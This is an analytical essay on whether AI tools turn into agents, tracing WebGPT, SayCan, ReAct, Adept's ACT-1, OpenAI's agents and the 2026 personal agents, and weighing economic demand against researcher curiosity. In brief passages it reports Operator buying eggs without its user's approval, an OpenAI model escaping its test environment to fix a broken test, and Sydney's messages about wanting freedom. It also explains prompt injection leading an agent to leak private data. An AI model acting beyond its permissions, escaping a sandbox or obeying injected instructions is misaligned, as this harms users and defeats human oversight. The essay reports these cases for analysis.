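This result counts against the strict form of the performance argument, at least for small models. But the researchers had to know which tool to run before they could supply its output. An agent that makes that choice itself is slightly less accurate but saves a person the work, which supports the economic argument. The experiment also provides little evidence about longer searches like the one in the Colorado example, where nobody could supply the second page without reading the first. Choosing what to look at is most likely to improve answers in searches like these.

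An available tool can make a model's answers worse even when the model doesn't use it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions, then repeated them with a related but useless tool available, such as a weather service for a question about the atmosphere. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 99.4% to 23.4%, though it used the tool in only 7.8% of cases. It correctly explained what an anemometer was without the tool, but replied that it could only provide information about the weather when a weather tool was available.

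The problem looks fixable. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were barely affected, and a short instruction explaining that tools are optional brought Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.4% back up to 93.8%. But the same instruction made some models less likely to use a tool when they needed it. GPT-OSS 20B's rate of calling the tool on questions that required it fell from 94% to 72%.

Other comparisons also show tools helping some models and hurting others. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (2025) asked models to locate old properties from their written descriptions. With tools, OpenAI's o4-mini improved modestly, but GPT-4.1's average error grew from 28.5 to 37.2 kilometres. GPT-4.1 got within five kilometres more often with tools, in 14% of cases instead of 5%, but its misses were worse.

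Better training may solve this. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models often use tools to look up things they already know, because they misjudge their own knowledge. Rewarding only correct final answers made the habit worse, since it didn't penalise unnecessary searches. A model trained to recognise what it knew used tools 82.8% less and became more accurate. Gwern would expect this of a system that learns when to act, though here the improvement came from acting less.

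### A summer's research without a real shop

Shunyu Yao and colleagues begin their paper by observing that people talk to themselves while they act. Their example is a cook who finds there is no salt and decides to use soy sauce and pepper instead. Psychologists call this inner speech and have linked it to planning and working memory. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model would also benefit from combining inner speech with action. Yao, the first author, was at Princeton and did the work during a Google internship, and the US National Science Foundation paid for part of it. Nothing in their account suggests that a customer or competitor was waiting for the result, so the curiosity explanation fits ReAct at least as well as it fits SayCan.

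They did see a practical advantage in how little human work ReAct needed. WebGPT had taken thousands of hours, while ReAct only required a few people to write down their thoughts next to their actions. The researchers also released their prompts and a version of the code for GPT-3, which did slightly better than PaLM on both HotpotQA and ALFWorld, so anyone with access to OpenAI's model could build a simple agent in an afternoon. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes ReAct as the dominant way of prompting agents that use tools, and *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in the same kind of loop. Curiosity is a less obvious explanation for so many later agents than for the first one.

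Yao and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that a language model connected to the outside world could look up private information or do something harmful. They therefore limited theirs to Wikipedia and WebShop and left out actions with lasting effects. The model could read Wikipedia but not edit it, and its purchases in WebShop were simulated.

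## ACT-1 and the market for agents, 2022 to 2026

ReAct's shopping was simulated. A few weeks before it came out, a San Francisco start-up called Adept had shown a model operating real websites. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) presented the system in short videos. In one, the user types a sentence and the model does a job in Salesforce, software for keeping track of customers, that might otherwise take "10+ clicks". ACT-1 is the only one of the four systems that came from a company founded to sell agents.

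### One sentence instead of ten clicks

Adept trained ACT-1, a Transformer neural network like GPT-3 and PaLM, to use software. It worked through a Chrome extension, which gave it a simplified rendering of the visible part of the page, in a form meant to work across different websites. The model then clicked, typed or scrolled, and used the result to choose its next action. WebGPT had worked in a similar loop but could only search and read, whereas ACT-1 could use any buttons and text boxes on the page.

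The Decoder's *Startup Adept shows off universal AI software control via text input* describes several of the videos. The model searched a property website for a home in Houston for a family of four, costing no more than $600,000. It found a refrigerator for under $1,000 on the classifieds site Craigslist and contacted the seller through Gmail. It also added a column to an Excel spreadsheet, making a mistake that it fixed after the user typed a hint.

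The message to the seller went further than anything in the other three projects because its recipient was a stranger. ACT-1 also took over steps that people were already doing by hand. In 2022, someone could ask a language model how to do something in Salesforce and then click through the instructions. ACT-1 was supposed to do the clicking, which makes it the closest of the four to a tool that people turned into an agent.

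Adept's blog never explained how the company had trained ACT-1 or how often it succeeded. Adept said it had sped up the videos, but not how many attempts it had made. It promised a technical post with much more detail, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *ACT-1*, a commentary from the time, predicted that a paper would appear shortly. But Adept's index of its posts, which runs from April 2022 to August 2024, lists no technical post on ACT-1. The next entry after the ACT-1 announcement, from January 2023, is about training models on longer texts. The nearest thing to the promised post came in October 2023, when Adept released a small version of a later model.

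The ten clicks are also less impressive than they sound. Someone who knows Salesforce can make them in well under a minute, and Adept admitted that ACT-1 had a lot of room to become faster, so such a user might have gained nothing. Beginners have the most to gain, because they could easily spend half an hour looking for instructions, and Adept expected them to become "power users" without training. But The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that a user who doesn't know how to do a task can't tell whether the model has done it properly.

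### What the founders and investors wanted

Adept gave two reasons for building ACT-1, the first a research ambition and the second closer to a business plan. It thought the clearest definition of general intelligence was a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, and a model trained to use all software looked like a practical route to one. It also believed that people would soon tell their computers what they wanted instead of doing the work by hand.

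Adept's founders had left jobs where they could have pursued the research. Ashish Vaswani, the chief scientist, was the lead author of the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer. In *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022), he said that Adept wanted machines to perform actions for people, "not just have conversations with them". Niki Parmar, the chief technology officer, said that Google set up its AI research to improve existing products, not to create new kinds. She said Adept could combine research and product, and she expected a basic product with customers within months.

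According to Parmar, Google did not offer the freedom to build a new product. A researcher who only wanted to know whether language models could act had little reason to leave, since Google was running SayCan at the time and would soon publish ReAct.

In Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022), Vaswani, one of the founders, imagined asking the product to help him see the latest Marvel film with friends. It would check everyone's calendar, find a suitable showing, buy the tickets and email the group. He hoped that, in an ideal world, millions of people would be using Adept's models within three or four years.

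Investors backed Adept before it had a product to sell. It raised $65 million in April 2022. In *A Human-Centric Path to AGI*, which explained the venture capital firm Greylock's investment, Motamedi (2022) wrote that existing models were excellent at understanding and generating text but "can't act", and that the next great advance would come from combining these abilities with action. In March 2023, Adept (2023) announced another $350 million. The investors included Microsoft and the venture arms of Workday and Atlassian, which sell the kind of office software that Adept wanted its model to operate. Deep Nishar of General Catalyst, which led the round, looked forward to AI moving beyond text and images into "the practical realm of knowledge worker actions". Adept still had only a prototype, according to SiliconANGLE's *Adept, creator of an AI assistant that automates software tasks, raises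 $350M* (2023).

Professional investors put $415 million into roughly the bet that Gwern's economic argument supports. This is good evidence about motives, though people word funding press releases carefully, and it doesn't show that anyone wanted to use the product. Investors were also hardly singling out agents in early 2023. According to SiliconANGLE, Microsoft had just put $10 billion into OpenAI, and Anthropic had raised $300 million twice. OpenAI's main product was then ChatGPT, which answered questions but left users to act on the answers.

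### What Adept managed to sell

Adept opened its technology to the public in November 2023, fourteen months after the videos, starting with Workflows, which let people automate repeated tasks on the web. Adept's *Introducing Adept Experiments* (2023) gives the example of a recruiter who sets up a workflow and can then, with one click, move a candidate to the next interview round and ask when they are free. The new model behind Workflows, ACT-2, worked from the pixels on the screen, so it could use pages whose underlying text was missing or unhelpful.

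Workflows was less agentic than the demonstration in one respect. ACT-1 had worked out the steps from a goal, whereas a task in Workflows was a series of actions such as "click" and "type". Adept expected that users would be able to give more abstract instructions only in the future. The company had found that the most valuable jobs were specific to one person or firm. Even the procedure for adding a sales lead to a database varies between companies, and a general model has no information about the local procedure until someone demonstrates it.

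Adept reported that its business customers got more than 95% reliability after working directly with the company to set up their workflows. If that means 95% of whole workflows, each step in a 24-step workflow would have to succeed about 99.8% of the time. If it means 95% of single steps, only 29% of such workflows would finish without an error. Either way, the figure depended on Adept's staff helping each customer, which doesn't get much cheaper with scale.

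In June 2024 Adept gave up its larger ambitions. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept* reported that Amazon had hired David Luan, the chief executive, and four other co-founders, and taken a non-exclusive licence to Adept's technology. Vaswani and Parmar had already left to start another company. Amazon hired about two thirds of the staff, according to *Amazon Onboards Adept*, and told GeekWire that around 20 people would remain. Adept said that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses would have required it to focus heavily on raising money to train models.

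Neowin's *Amazon poaches co-founders from agentic AI firm Adept* quotes a statement in which the company was, at that point, still describing "happy beta customers" and workflows with up to dozens of steps. GeekWire mentions that AI start-ups in general had high computing and labour costs and little revenue. Two years after promising a product within months, Adept had not shown that many people would pay for an agent.

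But Amazon wanted agents, and it hired people from Adept who knew how to build them. Rohit Prasad, who ran the team they joined, told employees that Adept's technology would speed up Amazon's plans for "digital agents that can automate software workflows". In March 2025 Amazon unveiled the result, Nova Act, a model and set of tools for building agents that work in web browsers. By the time Luan left Amazon in early 2026, Nova Act's customers included Hertz and 1Password, by his account in GeekWire. Adept seems to have failed because it was some years too early, though it was right about the product. People say this about most failed start-ups, but here the judgment is based on what other companies did next.

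### From plugins to trained agents, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to other companies' software in March 2023, with plugins that could, for example, search for flights on Expedia or prepare a grocery order with Instacart. OpenAI withdrew the plugins about a year later and replaced them with custom versions of ChatGPT that could also use outside software. Most of the plugins fetched information or prepared something for the user to complete, so they are poor evidence of whether people wanted ChatGPT to act for them.

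OpenAI's two agents of early 2025 are more informative. Operator, released in January to subscribers paying $200 a month, clicked and typed in its own browser. Deep research, released in February, spent several minutes reading web pages and then wrote a report. OpenAI trained both partly by reinforcement learning. Deep research is in effect a much stronger WebGPT, and reinforcement learning, which Nakano and colleagues had left out of their best system, was now central to the product.

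Adept had also planned to use reinforcement learning. In May 2022 it told Tech Brew that it would combine this method with material from tutorials and message boards to teach its models common software. According to LatestLY's *David Luan Resigns*, Luan later wrote that his laboratory at Amazon had scaled up training methods first developed at Adept and used reinforcement learning research to benefit paying customers. At least two large companies therefore chose the method that Gwern expected to win. Their choice is weaker evidence than a direct comparison like Nakano and colleagues', but companies that have to pay for the computing have some reason to choose well.

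People at OpenAI still gave research reasons for this work. At Operator's launch, Reiichiro Nakano, WebGPT's first author, said the project was about "removing one more bottleneck on our path toward AGI" (Axios, *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you*, 2025). Three years after WebGPT, he was working on a similar problem for what sounds like the same reason, but OpenAI was now charging for the result. A project can clearly serve both curiosity and commerce, and a researcher's stated motive is a poor guide to why a company pays for the work.

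OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that many Operator users asked it for things that deep research would have done better. A good number wanted information, even though Operator could press buttons for them. OpenAI did not say how many, and some may not have known which product did what. Still, Gwern's first prediction, that users will want an AI to act rather than advise, would not lead one to expect this result.

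OpenAI responded in July 2025 by merging the two into ChatGPT agent, which could research a question, fill in forms and edit spreadsheets on its own computer. It also kept deep research available for people who preferred longer, more detailed answers. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, ChatGPT agent scored 68.9%, which was 17.4 points higher than deep research. This fits the performance argument, since the agent had a visual browser and could run code as well as read pages. But OpenAI had also changed the model, so the extra actions may not explain the whole gain.

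The agent was still well behind people at some ordinary office work. It got 46% right on a test of editing real spreadsheets, compared with 71% for people. Most paying customers were limited to sending the agent 40 messages a month, and those on the most expensive plan to 400.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies were making their systems agentic because it made business sense, since users wanted it and investors were excited about it. The argument is plausible, but its evidence for 2025 is mostly what sellers said, and companies say similar things about products that nobody ends up buying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft had devoted a conference to the age of AI agents.

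### Ten million accounts

Better evidence came in the second half of 2026, when three large companies began selling personal agents to the public within two months of each other. Each agent could use a person's email, browser and other accounts without a new instruction at every step.

| Agent | Launched | Reported use by October 2026 | What the company said about cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Bot (SpaceX) | August | 800,000 paid weekly users | "Unsustainably high relative to revenue" |
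| Muse (Meta) | September | More than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada | Costly to run |
| Dots (OpenAI) | September | – | "Compute heavy" |

The Muse number is the largest. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave it to analysts on 21 October, about six weeks after the launch. Vaswani's hope of millions of users within three or four years had more or less come true, but for another company. The number of accounts doesn't show how many people use the product regularly, though. Meta's other apps have 3.64 billion daily users, and a company that can advertise to that many people can get ten million of them to try almost any product.

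The Grok Bot figure of 800,000 is smaller but more informative, because it counts paying users who came back at least weekly. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the number had doubled in a month. SpaceX's president said that businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers and used Grok Bot for sales, marketing, engineering and IT. Elon Musk, the chief executive, added that people used it more each week as it improved. This many paying users strongly suggests that agents interest people other than researchers.

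OpenAI at first offered its Dots agents only in plans costing $100 a month or more, then added them to the $20 plan nine weeks later, on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The subscription also covers the rest of ChatGPT, so its price doesn't show how much subscribers value the agents alone.

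Competition is much easier to find in 2026 than in 2022. Forlini (2026) writes in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that Muse's success convinced the industry that personal agents were the next step. OpenAI's staff had worked long hours to prepare their products for the September launch. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps, according to Bell (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*.

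One way to make that money is to take a share of what agents buy. Altman had suggested that OpenAI could charge a 2% fee on sales that came through deep research, according to a story archived in News Sniffer's *OpenAI launches personal assistant capable of controlling files and web browsers*. Deep research only gives advice, so a company can earn commission without having an agent complete the purchase. It can recommend a refrigerator and let the customer buy it. An agent that completes the purchase would probably produce more sales, since fewer customers would give up at the checkout.

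Products that mainly answer people also remained far larger than agents. ChatGPT's voice mode had 250 million users a week in November 2026, and OpenAI put the number of searches on ChatGPT at a fifth of Google's. The comparison is unfair to agents, which are newer and more expensive, but it does show that the market for advice can keep growing alongside the market for agents. Gwern's essay suggests that agents will replace tools, but so far people seem to be using agents in addition to tools.

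### Popular and unprofitable

In Gwern's economic argument, the person in the loop is the expensive part, but in 2026 it was often the machine. A chatbot answers a prompt once, while an agent may take dozens of steps, each of which uses computing power. This expense affected Grok Bot's customers. Musk called the bot's cost unsustainable in reply to someone who had used up a usage allowance four days early.

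A subscription makes the problem worse, because the most enthusiastic customers cost the most and pay no more. Suppose, with invented prices, that an agent uses 70 cents of computing on each task and a customer paying $20 a month gives it two tasks a day. The company spends $42 a month on that customer and loses $22. If the customer doubles their use, the company loses $64.

These losses make the user numbers harder to interpret. Heavy use at a price below cost shows that people like a subsidised agent. Gwern's prediction holds only if they keep using it when they have to pay the full cost, and most of them haven't yet had to. The losses don't show that agents are a bad idea, though. If each task saves the customer ten minutes, 70 cents is a bargain, and the company could charge by the task.

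But costs were falling quickly. OpenAI started sending Dots' easier tasks to smaller models in November. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by OpenAI's own measurement does the harder everyday tasks, such as ordering groceries and booking classes, at about one seventh of the cost of Dots' original model. In the invented example, that would cut the cost of each task to 10 cents and the customer's monthly cost to $6, turning the loss into a profit of $14. OpenAI said savings like this allowed it to offer Dots at $20.

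Meta plans to make Muse's computing ten times as efficient within a year and hopes to make large profits from it within several years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026). SpaceX has another reason to be careful, because it rents out computing power to Anthropic and Google. It could instead rent out the machines that run Grok Bot, at prices Musk said were rising. He nevertheless said Grok Bot might end up using most of the company's AI computing.

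OpenAI and Anthropic were both still losing money overall late in 2026. Those losses are weak evidence of whether agents make money, because both companies also spend heavily on training models and serving chatbots.

### Who still has to say yes

The fourth prediction was that firms would take people out of the loop as systems became more reliable. Adept's Workflows contained a small version of this. While a user was creating or testing a workflow, the model could do one action at a time. Once the workflow worked, the model ran the whole series automatically. Adept described the product as designed for human supervision, and every step was visible on the screen. But it also recommended running the recruiter's workflow in a background tab while the recruiter did something else, which meant nobody would be supervising the steps as they ran.

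OpenAI was stricter in 2025. It trained ChatGPT agent to ask permission before doing anything with real consequences, such as making a purchase. For some tasks, including sending emails, the user had to watch. The agent was supposed to refuse bank transfers.

There were good reasons for this. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that in February 2025 Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs without the approval of its user, a *Washington Post* columnist. OpenAI was also worried about prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page for an agent to find. A chatbot that follows them may give a wrong answer, but an agent logged in to the user's accounts might send private information to the attacker. A request for confirmation gives the user a last chance to stop it.

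By September 2026, the line between what an agent does on its own and what it needs permission for seems to have moved. In *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, Forlini (2026) reports that Dots work on their own and contact the user only when something needs review or attention. OpenAI's examples of actions that need permission were changing a password, permanently deleting data and installing software. They did not include purchases and emails, the main examples a year earlier. Users can also write their own rules about what a Dot may do and when it must ask. Since OpenAI gave only examples, it may still require confirmation for many purchases. But a system that works in the background and asks only about exceptions takes much less of its user's time than one that makes them watch it write an email.

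SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is a similar mixture of tool and agent. *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes the goal as an agent that could carry responsibility on its own. Its sample screen shows a launch post already live and a batch of receipts already collected, but also eight drafted introductions waiting for the user to send them and a presentation that needs the user's "yes". The agent has finished some jobs by itself and is still a tool for others. This division roughly fits the economic argument, since collecting a receipt twice does no harm and a bad introduction can't be taken back. The launch post fits less well, because it is public.

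All of this concerns how companies design their agents, and people may use them differently. If someone approves every request without reading it, the company can truthfully say that a human is in the loop, even though that person only slows the agent down. The user counts from Meta and SpaceX don't show how people use the agents, because they include both people who hand over a whole project and people who ask for a draft and rewrite it.

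The law may also have slowed the release of agents a little. OpenAI initially kept Dots out of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Forlini suggested that strict rules on personal data could be the reason, because an assistant that remembers its user's conversations and decisions collects a lot of it. Dots reached all three markets on 2 December, nine weeks after the launch. ChatGPT agent had also reached the European Economic Area and Switzerland later than other places.

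## Confirmed prediction or researchers' curiosity?

By 2023 people were arguing about whether Gwern had been right. One commenter on the forum post *AGI isn't just a technology* had followed the debate since Karnofsky started it and had almost accepted that tools would become agents. But the commenter wrote that language models show "a very surprising lack of agency", and that nobody who worried about AI seemed to have expected software to become so intelligent and stay so passive.

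The answer, apparently from Gwern, was that the models show "an enormous amount of agency". The respondent said that within weeks of GPT-3's release, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work by itself. Models such as Google's LaMDA got access to the live internet not long after, start-ups such as Adept followed, and OpenAI now offered hundreds of plugins for ChatGPT. The respondent attributed the trend to competition and money, and concluded, "Exactly as predicted." The plugins were available for about a year from March 2023, so the exchange probably took place then.

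### How accurate the list was

The respondent dated the command-line experiment to June 2020. OpenAI opened access to GPT-3 on 11 June, which leaves less than three weeks for the experiment, but people were certainly trying something similar. Towards Data Science's *The Way you Write Code Is About to Change* (2020), published on 18 June, opens with requests in plain English and the matching commands. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI's GPT-3*, a newsletter item on the launch, also mentions that the model could turn English into terminal commands.

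But a model that only translates a request into a command is still a tool, because the user decides whether to run the command. The respondent said "I think" when claiming that someone had built an autonomous version, and did not name that person.

A better documented experiment came a year later. In June 2021 the developer Sharif Shameem, posting as sharifshameem (2021), gave GPT-3 control of the Chrome browser and the objective "please buy me Airpods". Even after Shameem had simplified it, the code of a web page was too long for one prompt, so his program split it across several prompts, got a suggested action from each, and used another prompt to pick the best one. He did no fine-tuning and only put a few examples in the prompts. GPT-3 reached the product page and then got sidetracked by Walmart's privacy policy. The experiment took place six months before WebGPT, and its goal was a purchase,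 which OpenAI's system could not have made.

The LaMDA item is partly right. Google's paper *LaMDA* (2022) describes a chat model that could consult a calculator, a translator and an information retrieval system. According to the survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023), the retrieval system could return snippets from the open web with their URLs, and the model could keep querying its tools until it had enough for an answer. But *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* also notes that Google explained little about how retrieval worked, so it is unclear whether LaMDA searched the live internet or a stored copy. The paper on LaMDA appeared nineteen months after GPT-3's release. Facebook's chat system of July 2021 or WebGPT would have been a better example.

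Adept is the strongest item on the list because it raised money specifically to build models that act. The respondent also wrote that people could put language models into robots "without any training whatsoever". That is true of PaLM in SayCan, but the robot needed a lot of training before PaLM could direct it.

The outline of this history is right, though some of it happened more slowly than the respondent suggested. Competitive pressure is less certain as the explanation. Adept and the plugins were commercial, but a developer who has GPT-3 use Walmart's website for fun is not under that pressure.

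### What each side meant by agency

The sceptical commenter replied that perhaps the two of them understood agency differently. The commenter wrote that language models will use any tools they get, but that they react to a stimulus and then stop, with no noticeable drive to change the world to their liking.

This claim is about whether the models have aims of their own, while nearly everything on the respondent's list is about whether the models can act, so both people could be right. The one exception may be the respondent's passing mention of Sydney, a name for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 produced messages about wanting to be free. A sceptic could answer that a model trained on human writing will sometimes produce such messages whether or not it wants anything.

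The respondent also argued that training makes language models agents, because people are agents and learning to predict what they wrote amounts to behaviour cloning. This argument has some merit, and it helps to explain why PaLM could plan a robot's steps without further training. But if GPT-3 was already an agent when OpenAI finished training it, nobody had to turn it into one, and the history on the list doesn't confirm that tool AIs get turned into agents.

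The sceptic's complaint about the order of events is harder to answer. If the performance argument is right, systems that learn only from fixed data should fall behind, yet the most capable general systems of 2020 to 2023 were trained mainly to predict a fixed collection of text. The original post's writer replied that agency can be an advantage even though people would also make progress in other ways and then add agency to the result. This reply defends the economic argument well, but the performance argument less well.

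### Barak's forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, based a different view on the success of prediction. He agreed that agents would be useful and that people would build them, and he did not think humans must always stay in the loop. But he thought tools and agents would specialise more than compete. In his picture, a very large model trained to predict static data supplies nearly all the intelligence, and an agent is a light layer on top of it.

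He called the large model an "intelligence forklift". He estimated that training it took 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5. The rest went into an adapter that turned the model into a useful chatbot. A trading agent built on GPT-4 would have the same structure, with some fine-tuning and prompting added to a model whose knowledge came almost entirely from text.

Barak's argument for this is that experience takes time to gather, while text already exists. If training takes 3.6 trillion steps, he wrote, the model can't take an action and wait for a reward at each one. At one second per action, a single copy would need about 114,000 years. A million copies working at once would need only six weeks, but somebody would have to provide a million places for them to act, and most actions worth learning take longer than a second.

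WebGPT, SayCan and ReAct all fit this description, because each added little or no training to an existing language model. Adept published too little about ACT-1 to tell whether ACT-1 does.

One critic replied that Barak's claim was either less interesting or less true than he thought. The critic argued that intelligence and agency are different, but that the practical ways of producing one tend to produce the other. For example, a network that learns to do many difficult tasks will learn a lot about the world. In the critic's view, training on prediction alone produces mostly intelligence, but enough of it would eventually produce agency too, especially if the training data included records of what earlier models had done. The critic added that a good predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that there is competitive pressure to do so.

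The last point matters most here, and Barak had already largely accepted it. If the forklift is expensive and the adapter is cheap, a company that owns a forklift would be foolish not to try an adapter. His view therefore supports the economic argument but counts against the idea that agents learn better from the start. His 99.9% figure also describes an early stage, and it has probably fallen as companies have put more computing into reinforcement learning for products such as Operator and deep research.

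But the ease of building an adapter also supports the curiosity explanation. When one developer can make a language model act with a few prompts, plenty of people will do it just to see what happens.

### Five causes, and people who love making things

Chan and colleagues list five reasons to expect more agentic systems, and profit is only one of them.

Their economic case overlaps with Gwern's. They add that a more agentic system can find methods people would not have considered, because nobody has told it how to do the job. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a move that looked confusing in a game AlphaGo was winning overall.

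Armed forces have a similar incentive, since a side that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't. If one country deploys an autonomous system, others may rush to follow. Gwern also uses the military example, writing that the US Air Force had so much trouble hiring and keeping pilots to oversee its drones that their approval was in danger of becoming a rubber stamp. But none of the four language-model systems had a military purpose.

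Chan and colleagues also treat scientific curiosity and prestige as a serious cause. Researchers need publications and grants. Companies need impressive results to attract the best researchers, and governments like to show what their countries can do. Some leading scientists have larger ambitions. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", although he expected governments to misuse AI. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called creating beings much more intelligent than people "a great and glorious goal".

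The fourth factor, weak regulation, better explains why nothing stopped these projects than why anyone began them. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023, the proposed European law classified AI by its uses, and Britain was leaving AI to each industry's regulators. Neither approach covered the development of agentic systems as such.

Finally, agency may emerge without anyone designing it. Chan and colleagues point out that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improves a model's multi-step reasoning, which is useful for long tasks. If Anyone Builds It has more dramatic examples, including an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This factor probably best explains the timing of the four systems. OpenAI had been interested in browser agents for years before WebGPT, but it had lacked a model that could read.

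The curiosity explanation is consistent with the prediction that agents were coming. One forum writer considered whether governments could restrict agents and promote tools, but rejected the idea, arguing that people would make agents anyway "because ML researchers love making things". On this view, Gwern's conclusion is right even if nobody wants to buy an agent.

The people who tinkered with GPT-3 give some support to the curiosity explanation. Shameem described his shopping experiment as "pretty interesting". In September 2022 Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software company GitHub, wrote that he had been "playing with" GPT-3 in a browser for a couple of days (natfriedman, 2022). He called the result "just a toy" and promised to publish the code for others to improve. But he named two inspirations, Shameem's hack and "the impressive work Adept is doing". Adept's motives were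 largely commercial, so even Friedman's project had some indirect commercial influence.

Whether this work continues depends partly on its cause. Researchers who are merely curious are satisfied by a working demonstration and move on when the subject stops being new. Funders can also steer them towards something else. Customer demand is more persistent, because each improvement makes the product worth more.

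### What the makers said, side by side

| System | Reasons its makers gave | Who paid | Plans to sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | More truthful answers, practice at checking AI, and finding out whether a language model could work as an agent | OpenAI | None announced, though the team expected such systems to become a main way of learning about the world |
| SayCan | Giving a robot the everyday knowledge in a language model | Google and Everyday Robots | None in the paper, but Everyday Robots wanted to sell useful robots |
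| ReAct | Finding out whether reasoning in words helps a model to act, and the reverse | Google, through an internship, and the US National Science Foundation | None |
| ACT-1 | Building general intelligence, and letting people operate software by asking | Adept's investors | A product within months |

Three of the four projects were research and one, Adept, was a business. This count favours curiosity, and it understates the case because Adept also had a research ambition. But there are reasons to distrust such a simple count.

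One is that these four are a biased sample. People discuss them together because they act, so they could hardly show anything else. A fairer sample would come from a list drawn up for another purpose, such as GPT-3's first customers. Dynamically Typed, quoting Bloomberg, reports that Casetext used the model for legal research, MessageBird for customer service and Quizlet for study materials. OpenAI also mentioned Algolia, which sells search software, and Reddit. Most of these companies seem to have wanted text for a person to read. Anyone who judged the prediction by these customers in 2020 would have concluded that Karnofsky was winning the argument.

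Gwern could reply that he predicted a change, and that a list from the first week can't show one. A better test would be to pick a company for some other reason, such as its size, and follow it over time. OpenAI offered text generation in 2020 and a chatbot in 2022, then added plugins in 2023, Operator in 2025 and Dots in 2026. Each later product could do more on its own, though the chatbot remained by far the most popular.

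Chan and colleagues also list agentic systems that don't use language models. Google used reinforcement learning to control the cooling of its data centres, and Amazon applied it to its supply chain. Neither system was a demonstration, and the firms presumably kept them because they saved money. The two cases are good evidence that firms will sometimes let software act when doing so is profitable. But Chan and colleagues chose them as examples of agentic systems, so the cases can't show how common this was.

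### Who was curious and who was paying

The table's second column has a different weakness, which is that it records what researchers said, and the people who approve budgets may have had other reasons. Explaining its release of a commercial product in June 2020, OpenAI said that it cared most about making sure general AI benefits everyone, and that products were a way to get enough money to succeed. It added that the product had pushed it to concentrate on general-purpose technology that people could use. A researcher who joined OpenAI to work on truthfulness could honestly describe the motive for WebGPT while working for a company that needed products to sell.

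This objection is fair, but it can go too far. If a stated commercial motive counts as evidence for Gwern, and a stated scientific motive counts as a cover for a commercial one, then nothing researchers say about their motives could count against him. Researchers can also present a scientific motive as a commercial one. Adept's founders had to persuade investors, and a scientist who wants to build general intelligence has good reason to talk about customers when asking for $65 million.

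How organisations spend their money is more informative. OpenAI published WebGPT but did not sell it, which looks more like research than a race. Alphabet closed Everyday Robots soon after SayCan, so it had limited patience with robots that earned nothing. Hilton's public exchange with Habryka and Christiano about WebGPT also suggests research rather than a race, since the people closest to the project argued mostly about safety research and risk.

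The two explanations may also be compatible. A laboratory can hire curious people and let them choose experiments that interest them, while its funding depends on the expectation that some of the results will make money. OpenAI's statement from 2020 fits this account very well. Chan and colleagues' point about prestige does too, because a company that publishes exciting work finds it easier to hire people who will later build its products.

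This is probably the most realistic picture of OpenAI and Google in those years, but it supports Gwern less than it seems to. Companies also funded work on protein folding, board games and image generation because they expected to profit, so OpenAI's funding of WebGPT doesn't show that it expected agents in particular to be profitable. To show that, one would want evidence that the company chose agents over something else it could have built with the same people and computers. Only Adept clearly made that choice.

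Looking at how the work changes over time distinguishes the two motives better than interviews do. In 2021, a model that could click a link was novel enough to publish a paper about. By late 2026, nobody will become famous for building an agent that books an exercise class, so companies that still spend heavily on making agents do this more cheaply must have some other reason.

### How much a demonstration should count

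A small calculation shows why the four systems are such weak evidence by themselves. Under the "demand" hypothesis, Gwern's economic argument is right, and many people will prefer an agent to a tool once the agent works fairly well. Under the "curiosity" hypothesis, researchers enjoy building agents, but few people will want to pay for them. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses are equally likely.

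Bayes' rule says how far each observation should move them. They multiply the odds by the probability of the observation under "demand" divided by its probability under "curiosity". All the probabilities below are invented:

| Observation | Probability under "demand" | Probability under "curiosity" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers soon show language models that act | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
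| Within five years, hundreds of thousands of people pay for agents | 60% | 15% | 4 |

The demonstrations raise the probability of "demand" only from 50% to 51%, because they are almost certain under either hypothesis. The sales then raise it to 81%, because paying customers would be much less likely if only researchers cared.

Counting the four systems separately would not raise the probability much. Even if each independently multiplied the odds by 1.06, the probability would be 55%. They also weren't independent, since Google worked on both SayCan and ReAct and used the same language model for both, and two of Adept's founders had come from Google.

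The answer depends on the invented numbers. Someone who thinks that researchers without a commercial reason had only a 50% chance of making language models act should move to 66% after the demonstrations alone. But 50% seems too low, given that Shameem did it for fun.

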